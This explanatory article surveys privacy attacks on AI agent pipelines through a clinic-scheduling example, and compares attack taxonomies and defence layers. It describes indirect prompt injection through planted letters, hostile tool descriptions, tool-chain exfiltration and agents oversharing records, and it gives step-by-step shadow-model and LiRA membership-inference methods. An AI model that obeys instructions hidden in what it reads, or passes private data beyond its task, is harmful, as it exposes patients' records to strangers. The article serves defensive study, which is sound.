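# Privacy attacks on AI agent pipelines: types, targeted components and where defences belong

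## How an AI agent pipeline handles private data

An AI agent pipeline consists of a large language model and the software that lets it act: tools it can call, documents it can search, a memory of past interactions, and often other agents that do part of the work. Businesses connect these pipelines to mailboxes, calendars, customer files and medical records because an assistant could do little without any of them. These connections also expose more data to privacy attacks. A plain chatbot can reveal only what is in its training data and the current conversation, whereas an agent can fetch a record that nobody mentioned and send it to someone.

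*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrids of conventional programs and AI models. In a conventional program, data follows routes that programmers set, and type systems and access controls enforce those routes. In an agent, any text the model reads can appear in anything it writes, including the arguments of its next tool call, and most attacks on pipelines exploit this.

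### One request at a clinic

Suppose a clinic runs a scheduling assistant. A patient, Ana Ruiz, asks it to move Thursday's follow-up visit to next week and tell her whether she still owes anything for her last visit. Answering these routine requests takes her data through every part of the pipeline.

The clinic's application combines her message with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant may do. These form the start of the context, which is all the text the model reads at one step. The context grows to include retrieved passages, tool descriptions and tool results as the work goes on. The model then plans to find the appointment, look for free slots, change the booking, ask about the bill and reply. Some pipelines use one model to plan and another to carry out the steps, but the clinic uses a single model for both.

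To find the appointment, the assistant searches its knowledge base, which here is the store of patient records. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the passages closest in meaning to a query and copies them into the context. The model chooses when to search and for what, so, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out, nobody can list in advance the documents an agent will access. The task needs only the date and the doctor's name from Ana's visit summary, but the summary also includes her diagnosis and medication. If the search ranks passages by similarity without checking whose they are, it can also return another patient's follow-up.

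Agent memory is a separate store of notes that the agent writes about its interactions and searches in later ones. In the spring, Ana asked the clinic to avoid Monday mornings because she attends a counselling group then. The agent's note of this is useful now, and the agent will retrieve it on other occasions too.

The assistant looks up free slots in the calendar through a tool, a function the model calls by writing out its name and arguments. The clinic's calendar and email tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, up fourfold within the year. In MCP's terms, the clinic's application is the host, and each tool sits behind a server. According to the MCP documentation, servers should receive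 only the contextual information they need and should be unable to read the whole conversation or see into one another, while the full history stays with the host. These rules limit what a server receives automatically, but not what the model writes into a call. A calendar entry needs a name, a doctor and a time, but it also has a free-text description field, where the model may put the reason for the visit.

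The question about the bill goes to a second agent that handles billing. The scheduling assistant writes it a message, and the model again determines how much of Ana's file that message includes. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a case of oversharing found in an audit of real multi-agent healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that would have passed any output check, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

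Finally, the application displays the reply, makes any links or image references in it live, and writes a log. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, warns that application logs may store entire interactions, including data that tools retrieved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, describes the conflict this creates in medicine. A medical agent capable of catastrophic error has to be auditable, but the audit trail may itself contain intimate patient information.

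### When exposure becomes a leak

Ana reads a two-sentence answer. By then her diagnosis may sit in the model's context, a calendar entry, the billing agent's messages and a log, without anyone outside the clinic having seen it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, give this difference a formal shape. They model a pipeline as a chain:

$$S \xrightarrow{\text{Sel}} z \xrightarrow{\text{Asm}} x \xrightarrow{\text{Exec}} y \xrightarrow{\text{Obs}} o$$

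Here $S$ is the sensitive source, such as the patient records. Selection picks out some content $z$, say the passages that a search returns. Assembly puts them into the context $x$, execution produces a result $y$, and $o$ is whatever an attacker can observe of it, which may be a reply, the arguments of a tool call or a trace of the run. For attack attempt $j$, let $U_j$ be the set of private items that the system selected and $V_j$ the set that the attacker can recover from $o_j$. If a search pulls in four patients' records and the reply reveals two of them, $U_j$ has four members and $V_j$ has two. An attacker with $n$ queries to spend tries to make

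$$\left|\bigcup_{j=1}^{n} V_j\right|$$

as large as possible. The union matters, because a second query that brings back the same two patients gains nothing.

In this scheme, exposure covers any private item the system uses, needed or not. A narrower notion, internal exposure, is more useful for judging a design. It means private data reaching a part of the pipeline that does not need it, whether or not an outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues build their benchmark on something close to this. For each scenario, they list a vault of sensitive fields and the subset that the task requires. Any other vault field that appears in a channel counts as a leak, even if the channel runs between two agents of the same organisation. They judge whether a field appears by similarity of meaning, using a set threshold. Their leak rate therefore includes cases in which no outsider obtained any data.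 They treat leakage as a proxy for "real harm", their separate term for actual misuse by an unauthorised party.

Exposure within the pipeline matters even when no outsider is involved, because an attacker who later reaches the billing agent could take whatever it holds. The law also restricts internal use. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that the health-privacy rules known as HIPAA limit both uses of health information inside an organisation and disclosures by it to the minimum necessary. A clinic must identify which staff need which categories of information, and if a job needs the entire record, the clinic must state and justify that in its policy. Disclosures to a health care provider for treatment are exempt, so Ana's cardiologist may receive the full file. The exemption does not cover a billing clerk or, presumably,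 an agent doing the clerk's job.

### Contextual integrity

The different treatment of the cardiologist and the clerk fits a theory that much research on agent privacy has adopted. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that gathering information and passing it on must both follow the norms of the particular setting, and that a flow of information that violates those norms is a breach of privacy.

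Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. Ana's doctor can send her diagnosis to a specialist in confidence without any loss of privacy. If the billing agent receives the same diagnosis instead, the flow breaks a norm, even though the information has not left the building. Nissenbaum ties these norms to the purpose of the setting rather than to secrecy itself. In medicine, patients who fear that their information will spread may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can also override a patient's wishes, as when public health officials need to trace a contagious disease.

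*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a problem with agent memory that it calls contextual migration, in which a system holds information legitimately in one setting and carries it into another where different norms apply. The assistant had good reason to remember Ana's counselling group when choosing a time. But if she later asks it to write to her employer about an absence, it may mention the group in the letter, even though nobody has broken into the system.

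Applied research often cites contextual integrity but applies it loosely. El Yagoubi and colleagues base their definition of leakage on the theory and then test for data minimisation, although Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with minimisation or to treat every leak as a harm. Kim and colleagues cite a position paper which found that many works simplify the flows and pay too little attention to the norms. This does limited damage in the clinic example, since Nissenbaum herself allows a reduced set of parameters where the setting already fixes several of them, as in a hospital's access system. Simplifying seems riskier for a personal assistant that deals with health, work and family in one afternoon, because somebody has to decide whose norms apply before a list of permitted fields can be useful.

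### Where an attacker can stand

An ordinary user can extract private data without technical access. Another patient with a valid login, for example, can phrase questions so that the search selects other people's records and the reply repeats them. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who types ordinary inputs and knows little beyond the application's purpose, or at most also knows whether it searches by wording or by meaning.

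An outsider plants content without logging in, by emailing the clinic or putting text on a web page the assistant is likely to visit, and waits for the agent to read it.

A hostile tool supplier writes the tool name and description that the agent reads, and the supplier's code receives the arguments of every call to the tool. *ContextLeak* (2026) shows that a crafted name and description can induce an agent to choose the tool and pass it the agent's context as arguments. The tool's code can do more than receive arguments, because it inherits the agent's privileges. *MalTool* (2026) lists possible behaviours that include reading local files, such as the agent's memory, the knowledge base and the user's credentials, and sending their contents to a remote server.

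An observer reads the agent's logs or watches the timing and order of its network traffic, without interacting with the agent. In a review of literature up to October 2025, Kim and colleagues named tool timing, call sequences and traffic patterns as possible side channels, but knew of no study that had attacked agents through them.

Agents often leak private data without an attacker. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three ways in which an agent overshares. At the clinic, the assistant might state the diagnosis in an email that only had to give a time, or put it in a calendar description that the whole front desk can read. It might also leave the diagnosis out but tell Ana's employer that she will spend the morning at the oncology unit, which lets anyone infer it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studies cooperative agents that have to share some information to finish a task but include too much.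 An agent can also send information to the wrong person, as in Google's example of an email that goes to the wrong Mike.

### What the attacks obtain

Exfiltration moves the private data itself out of the pipeline to somewhere the attacker can read it. For example, Ana's record could end up in a stranger's mailbox.

In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record is in a training set, knowledge base or memory, without necessarily recovering its contents. The term comes from work on training data, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines it as estimating whether a candidate sample was used in training. Some attackers practise on shadow models, which they train to imitate the target. Confirming that a person's record is in an addiction clinic's data effectively reveals a diagnosis, while the same finding for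 a general clinic reveals little.

Context theft extracts information from the agent's context. *ContextLeak* targets users' prompts, the conversation history and the list of available tools. Attackers also target system prompts, and this may harm the developer because, as Kim and colleagues note, prompts and tool descriptions can encode proprietary knowledge.

Tool-chain abuse leaks data through a sequence of tool calls that are each acceptable alone. The clinic's assistant is allowed to look up a record, create a document, and share a document with an outside address, as it does with referral letters. If it makes those calls in that order with the wrong address, it leaks Ana's file, even though no single call gives a reason to stop. The attacker gets the same result as in any other exfiltration, but by a different route. The attack families overlap elsewhere too. For example, a conversation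 leaked through a tool's arguments is both context theft and exfiltration.

### Instructions hidden in data

An outsider without a login usually attacks through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers assumed that a model's attacker would be the person typing. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was affected by text on a web page that the model could read but the user could not see. An attacker can leave such text on a page or in a code repository and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send it directly by emailing an assistant that processes incoming mail. A clinic whose assistant reads referral letters could be attacked directly in the same way.

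The weakness exists because the model receives the system prompt, Ana's message, the retrieved records and the referral letter as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes). Developers put special markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail, so neither guarantees that the model won't treat a sentence in the letter as a command.

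In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the data to the database separately from the command, but a language model receives both in a single input. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone writes prompts that get a model to break its own rules. He complains that developers who confuse the two ignore the risk of prompt injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

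An injected instruction can't cause a data leak unless the agent can access private data and send it out. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The clinic's assistant meets these conditions through its patient records, incoming mail and outgoing mail. The email tool alone would meet all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends replies.

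The condition people most easily overlook is that data needs a way to leave the system. An image that the application loads automatically can carry data in its web address, and so can a link that the user clicks. Google also lists documents that an agent creates and shares. Willison had collected dozens of such cases by mid-2025, many of them from commercial products. He sees MCP as part of the problem because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and tools that look harmless individually can together meet all the conditions.

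Removing any one condition blocks this kind of theft. The clinic might, for instance, let the assistant write only to addresses already on a patient's file and stop its reply window from loading outside images. The rule does not prevent oversharing or stop every attack. A patient who tries to get other people's records from the assistant needs no planted letter and reads the answer on their own screen, and membership inference can work from replies alone.

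### Seven places for a defence

Private data can escape from a model's weights, its context, a retrieval store, a log, a memory or a tool's output, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* argues that each calls for different mitigations. It helps to sort protections by the system layer where they act, and the clinic's system has seven layers.

| Defence layer | What it governs | A protection at the clinic |
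|---|---|---|
| Training | What the model learns, including how it treats commands in retrieved text | The developer keeps patient records out of the training data |
| Data store | What the knowledge base and memory hold, and who may read it | A search on Ana's behalf returns only Ana's records |
| Context assembly | Which text enters the context at each step | Software removes the diagnosis before the model reads the visit summary |
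| Tool gateway | Which tools load and which individual calls may run | The gateway rejects a calendar entry with a medical reason in its description |
| Orchestration | The plan of a whole task, with its sequences of calls and flows of data | The task halts if a shared document contains text from a patient record |
| Agent messaging | What agents send one another | The billing agent receives a name and an invoice number |
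| Infrastructure | Model serving and shared caches, the display of links and images, outbound network connections | The reply window loads no images from unknown servers |

A layer can stop only what passes through it. The tool gateway checks each call separately, so it may allow the lookup, the new document and the sharing, and only the orchestration layer can connect them. If the agents exchange messages directly, neither layer will catch a medical record sent to the billing agent. A malicious tool description takes effect when the model reads it, before there is any call to reject, so choosing which tools to load is as important as checking how they are used.

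In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange controls by stage of the agent's loop (perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning) rather than by layer. They filter the input, check the plan and require permission for actions, with logging throughout. The two schemes are compatible, but arranging controls by layer is more practical because it shows who has to do the work. For example, the clinic can quickly change its own database permissions, while another company usually controls the model's training.

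Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, applies at every layer. Each component gets the minimum access its task requires. Google recommends that an agent's privileges adapt to each request, but the rule becomes hard to follow when a request changes halfway through. Ana began by moving an appointment. If she adds that the new tablets make her dizzy, the message to her doctor must include the details that the clinic's software has just removed from the context.

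## How published surveys classify the attacks

Surveys of attacks on agents often classify the same attack differently, mainly because they use different criteria. Suppose a stranger emails the clinic a referral letter that contains hidden instructions, and the clinic's software files the letter in the knowledge base. Days later, a search for Ana's follow-up returns the letter along with her record. The assistant follows the instructions and emails the record to the stranger. Depending on the survey, this is a memory leak, a data theft, a hijacked goal or a misused tool.

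### Where the categories come from

Bhosale, Chandre and colleagues (2026), in *The dark side of autonomous intelligence*, sort leaks by component. They collected leak scenarios from published studies, matched each to a part of the agent, and merged those that involved the same part. The result is five pathways: memory, tools, planning, communication between agents, and feedback loops, in which an agent reuses its earlier results and may expose the same data again. They report analysing 18 studies of agent security and privacy but list only 16, and some of those concern other subjects, such as data leaks in electric-power networks and the effect of European privacy law on internet interconnection. They also credit AgentPoison, an attack on agent memory, to a paper about exchanging encrypted models. The pathways are a sensible list of an agent's parts, but the evidence is too thin to treat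 them as a pattern found across 18 studies.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. The seven goals are stealing data, subverting the agent's behaviour, gaining privileges, wasting resources, committing fraud, keeping long-term access and compromising the supply chain. Some goals are mainly a means to others, as when an attacker gains privileges to steal data. The paper also lists entry points, five classes of attacker and five multi-step attack paths. The researchers narrowed about 100 candidate works to about 40 for full reading. They graded their sources from A (peer-reviewed work with released materials or formal proofs) to D (industry reports).

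Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and rejected the idea of a single sorting principle. They describe each of 32 threat families with four sets of labels:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains the surfaces a threat affects, such as memory or tools. $\mathcal{B}$ contains the boundaries it crosses, such as that between an agent and a tool, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the security properties it violates, such as confidentiality. $\mathcal{A}$ contains the architectures in which researchers have tested the threat, so an architecture missing from this set isn't necessarily safe. A threat can have several labels in each set.

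The other two classifications depend less on academic literature. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, worked from the specification of the Model Context Protocol. At each layer, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They then compared the candidate threats with existing security lists and dropped any that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. They grouped the remaining 38 threats into five categories by the kind of remedy each needs.

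The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of top risks for developers, relied on expert opinion. It credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with helping to develop its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which runs from agent goal hijack to rogue agents (OWASP, 2025). The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes a review board and thousands of comments but gives no formula for the order of the risks (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

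### One letter in five classifications

Applying each work's own definitions to the planted letter gives these results:

| Classification | Sorts by | Where the letter belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Bhosale and colleagues | Component | Memory, which includes document stores, and tools |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Attacker's goal | Data exfiltration |
| Shen and colleagues | Weakness in MCP, grouped by remedy | Poisoned resource content, indirect prompt injection, chained tools, and exfiltration through tool output |
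| OWASP | Priority for developers | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning |
| Baek and colleagues | Four sets of labels | Affects reasoning, stored knowledge and tools; crosses the boundary with the environment or a tool; violates goal integrity, authorisation and confidentiality; tested on single agents |

Treating component, goal and entry point as separate axes removes much of this disagreement, since any of them can change while the others stay the same. If the letter told the assistant to cancel every appointment, the attack would still enter through the letter and misuse a tool, but its goal would be disruption. If the stranger hid the instructions in a tool description, only the entry point would change. The letter could also make the assistant copy Ana's diagnosis into a memory shared with other patients' sessions, and the leak would then come from memory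 instead of the email tool. The clinic can use the goal to identify what it could lose, and the entry point and component to decide where to look for a fix. Researchers have also used other axes. El Yagoubi and colleagues divide leaks among seven channels, and Huang and colleagues measure what an observer can recover.

OWASP's list names some entries after an effect on the agent, such as goal hijack, and others after a component, such as tool misuse. The clinic's letter fits three of the entries as described in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides on the list (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The slides put a very similar email attack on Microsoft's Copilot under goal hijack, leaks through permitted sequences of tool calls under tool misuse, and poisoned document stores under memory poisoning.

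Sources also disagree on how to classify real incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list an attack on GitHub's MCP server as a supply-chain vulnerability. Shen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same attack, in which files planted in public code repositories led an assistant to leak data from private ones. They use it as evidence for indirect prompt injection, chained tools and exfiltration, and their cross-reference matches those threats to three OWASP entries, none of which is supply chain. The number of incidents in each category would therefore depend on whose classification was used.

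MCP-38 is more precise, but it covers only what passes through the protocol. If the clinic searches its records without MCP, the scheme covers the email but not the filing and retrieval of the letter. If the clinic uses MCP throughout, the letter involves four threats in three categories, and each category suggests a different place to stop it. But the categories overlap. Poisoned resource content and indirect prompt injection both describe instructions hidden in material that an MCP tool returns, yet Shen and colleagues group the first with poisoned tool descriptions. Their remedy for that whole category is to check the tools' descriptions, which would not catch the instructions in the letter.

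They also examined five security tools and concluded that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their lists for the individual tools contain only ten different threats. Of the four threats in the letter, those lists include only exfiltration through tool output.

The four-part description by Baek and colleagues captures most of the attack, but it leaves out the order of events. Dehghantanha and Homayoun supply that with their paths. One path runs from a poisoned document index through a later query to the response, and another from outside content through the model to a tool. The letter follows the first path until the search returns it, then the second until the email leaves. They also propose a measure of how close untrusted input is to a privileged action. If $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs, $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions, and $G$ a map of which stages can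 influence which, then

$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\; \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

Privilege-escalation distance (PED) normally counts each link in the map as one step. A larger value means more barriers between a stranger's text and a tool such as email. Because PED only counts steps, a useless check adds as much distance as a good one.

### Attacks that cross components

Bhosale and colleagues report two tests of their five pathways. For completeness, every attack in the literature they surveyed had to fit at least one pathway, and for non-overlap, each pathway had to correspond to a distinct boundary in the architecture. The planted letter attack meets the completeness requirement, but it fits two pathways, because the letter enters through the document store, which they count as memory, and Ana's record leaves through the email tool. The non-overlap test therefore applies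 to the definitions of the pathways and doesn't guarantee that each attack fits only one.

A later check in the same work has a similar limit. Bhosale and colleagues matched 27 documented scenarios to "one or more" of six leakage codes. Two of the codes concern memory, two concern tools, and none covers planning, so the check does not test the original five pathways. Their case studies also involve more than one component. For example, they attribute one leak between sessions to interactions among planning modules, memory stores and external tools.

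This matters if the clinic uses a pathway to decide what to repair. If it treats the letter as a memory problem and cleans up the knowledge base, the next letter could still reach the assistant directly from the inbox. A rule limiting email to addresses on the patient's file would stop this theft in either case.

### Coverage, frequency and severity

Surveys can show which attacks researchers have described and which settings they have neglected. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that test attacks and have released code, data or other materials. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they examined use single agents, and they found less work on compromises that last from one session to the next. They describe how mature this evidence is but give no overall score. They also warn that these gaps apply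 to the studies they selected, which excluded any without released materials.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's evidence grades suggest a similar weakness. The evidence for attacks on tools and retrieval is mostly graded A or B, while the evidence for defences against threats to groups of agents and across a system's lifecycle is still mostly graded C, the grade for preprints.

The clinic cannot learn from either kind of review how often an attack happens. Shen and colleagues accept a laboratory demonstration as sufficient evidence, so their list can include threats that have never harmed anyone. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call all ten of OWASP's agentic risks "lived experience", but they name a specific incident for only six in their post.

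OWASP's separate list for language-model applications ranks risks mostly by expert judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the August 2026 edition put prompt injection first for the third year running, even though recorded incidents were relatively few. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes carried about 75% of the weight and incident data the rest. The data came from a set of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts may be right about prompt injection, since victims can easily fail to notice it.

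Severity is even harder to classify. Bhosale and colleagues rate memory leaks as critical and give them a range of 60–80%, compared with 30–45% for leaks through tools, planning or messages between agents. They derived these figures from attack success rates in published experiments, which measure how often an attack worked in a particular set-up, not how much harm it did. An attack that extracts appointment times in seven attempts out of ten could do less harm than one that extracts an HIV diagnosis in one attempt out of twenty.

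Studies also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues recommend separating three levels: a changed response from the model, a changed plan or action by the agent, and a verified effect on the outside world. At the clinic, the assistant might write that it will forward Ana's record, then call the email tool, but the tool gateway might block the message. An experiment that scores the written reply would count this as a success, even though the stranger received nothing.

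### Matching attacks to defence layers

It helps to record the targeted component, the attacker's position and what the attacker gains as separate items before deciding which layer is the best place for a defence.

| Component at risk | Attack | Attacker's position | What the attacker obtains | Defence layer and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A crafted tool description induces the agent to pass its context as arguments | Hostile tool supplier | System prompt, conversation or list of tools | Tool gateway: it can refuse to load the tool before the model reads the description |
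| Knowledge base | Queries draw out other people's passages or test whether a document is present | Ordinary user | Text of records, or the fact that a record exists | Data store: access rules limit what any query can return |
| Trained model, attacked through shadow models | Membership inference compares the model's outputs with patterns learned from shadow models | Anyone who can query the model and train a similar one | Whether a record was in the training data | Training: this is where the model comes to treat members differently |
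| Agent messages | One agent sends another more than its task needs, or a compromised agent asks for it | Someone who controls an agent or can read its messages | Private fields from the sender's context | Agent messaging: a check on the final reply never sees these messages |
| Agent memory | Questions bring back notes from other people's sessions | Ordinary user of an agent with shared memory | Details of past interactions | Data store: separate memories leave nothing of other users' to retrieve |
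| Multi-tool sequences | Permitted calls combine to move a record out | Outsider who plants content | Whole records, at an address the attacker can read | Orchestration: it can connect the lookup with the later email |

An attack can belong in more than one row. The planted letter fits best under multi-tool sequences, because the record leaks when the assistant follows a lookup with an email. The clinic could also screen letters before filing them, but the screen would have to recognise every way of wording a hidden instruction. The orchestration layer can more easily detect that text from a patient's record is being sent to an unknown address.

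The third row should be read differently because shadow models are the attacker's tools, not part of the clinic's pipeline. No patient's data leaks from them. The component at risk is the trained model that the attacker then queries, such as one the clinic had trained further on old patient letters. Blocking tool calls or outgoing mail would not protect that model.

Baek and colleagues leave out generic membership inference because it needs no mechanism specific to agents. That is reasonable for a survey of agent threats, but a clinic assessing its own system should still include the attack. A patient whose letter was in the training data faces this risk whether the model works as an agent or only answers questions.

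## Membership inference and shadow models in theory and at scale

Suppose the clinic trains an existing language model further on old patient letters (fine-tuning) and lets patients use it. Ana's former partner has a copy of one of her letters and wants to know whether the clinic trained on it. A yes would confirm that she was a patient there, which at a specialist clinic could also reveal her diagnosis.

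A model can also reveal things about people who never contributed data. If it learns that a drug often causes dizziness, that applies to Ana whether or not the clinic used her letter. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets such general facts aside and measures only the extra risk to people whose records were used for training.

### The membership game

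Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Heads means picking a record from the training set, and tails means drawing a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model, and guesses how the coin fell. The attacker may also draw other records from the population for practice.

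An attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data without using the model is right half the time, if members and non-members are equally likely. Most attacks score the record and answer "member" if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

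The simplest score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the record. Training reduces the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests membership. But some records are easy for any model to predict. A routine appointment reminder will have a low loss even if the clinic never trained its model on it.

### Shadow models

The attacker would like to compare how the clinic's model treats members and non-members, but does not know which records are which. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training imitations whose members the attacker does know:

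1. Gather records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models, each on a random part of those records. Use the same type of model as the target, or the same commercial training service.
3. Query every shadow model with its own training records and with records it has not seen. Label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart.
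5. Query the target with the record in question and pass the output to the attack model.

They showed several ways for an attacker to gather the records. The attacker can use a noisy version of the real data or generate records from general statistics about the population. An attacker with neither can start from a random record and keep any change that makes the target model more confident. They warn that this method may fail when there are too many possible inputs to search, as with high-resolution images. Free-text letters would probably be difficult for the same reason.

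They attacked models built with Google's and Amazon's training services without knowing what type of model either used. On shopping records, median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would score 50%. Training the shadow models on fully synthetic data still gave 90% against Google's. They also attacked a model that predicted a patient's main procedure from Texas hospital records, using only ten shadow models. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records the attack flagged were in the training data. The hospital model was right on 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. This kind of gap, called overfitting, is a common reason membership inference works.

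*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reported that a simple threshold attack came surprisingly close to the accuracy of attacks that use shadow models. This made shadow models seem hardly worth the computation until researchers changed how they measured an attack's success.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, uses shadow models to judge each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many of them, arranging the data so that each candidate record is in the training set of half. Every shadow model then gives its confidence $p$ in the correct answer for that record, and the attacker converts it to

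$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because the converted values roughly follow a normal curve. The "in" models give one curve, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and the "out" models give another. If the target's converted confidence is $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, the attacker computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

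where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at that point.

Suppose the clinic's model sorts letters by department and assigns Ana's letter to the right one with 95.3% confidence, so $\phi_{\text{obs}} = 3$. Her condition is rare. The "in" models average 3 on this letter and the "out" models average 1 (73% confidence), both with a variance of 1. The observed value is at the centre of the "in" curve and two standard deviations from the centre of the "out" curve, so $\Lambda = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The observed confidence is therefore about seven times as likely if the clinic's model trained on the letter as if it did not.

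The clinic's model is equally confident on a routine reminder. The "in" models average 3.2 and the "out" models 3.0, because the reminder is easy to predict whether or not a model was trained on it. $\Lambda$ is 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. An attack based on loss alone would have given both letters the same score.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that thresholding a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test at any fixed false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test because it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes normal distributions, so a better attack may exist. LiRA also requires training new models after the attacker chooses a record. An offline version avoids this by training only "out" models in advance and measuring how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found it only slightly weaker. According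 to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack of its kind at very low false-positive rates.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to measure an attack. They compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of patients with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time on everybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first is dangerous to a few people and the second is useless.

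The same thing happened in their experiments. The loss attack was about 60% accurate against an image classifier. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members, while LiRA found 8.4% of them, although LiRA's average accuracy was only about four percentage points higher.

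Low false-positive rates matter even more outside the game, where members are usually far fewer than half of the candidates. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the clinic's training data. An attack that finds 70% of members at a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 70 people. It also flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

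$$\frac{70}{70 + 99} \approx 41\%$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, nearly 99% of the same attack's flags would be correct. The attack can still do harm when most of its flags are wrong, because a flag raises the chance that someone on the list is a patient from 1% to 41%, which could be enough for an insurer or a blackmailer to act on.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Experiments show what known attacks achieve. Differential privacy limits every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ only in whether one person's data is present. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition: $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set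 $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one person's data can barely change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ include Ana's letter and $D'$ leave it out, and let $S$ contain all the models that would make the attacker answer "member". Then $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$ is the attack's true-positive rate and $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$ is its false-positive rate. Therefore

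$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

which is the form given by Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a 1% false-positive rate, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members on average. In the search through 10,000 people, that means about three correct flags among 99 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of flags are right. The protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 4.6$, the bound at a 1% false-positive rate reaches 100% and rules nothing out.

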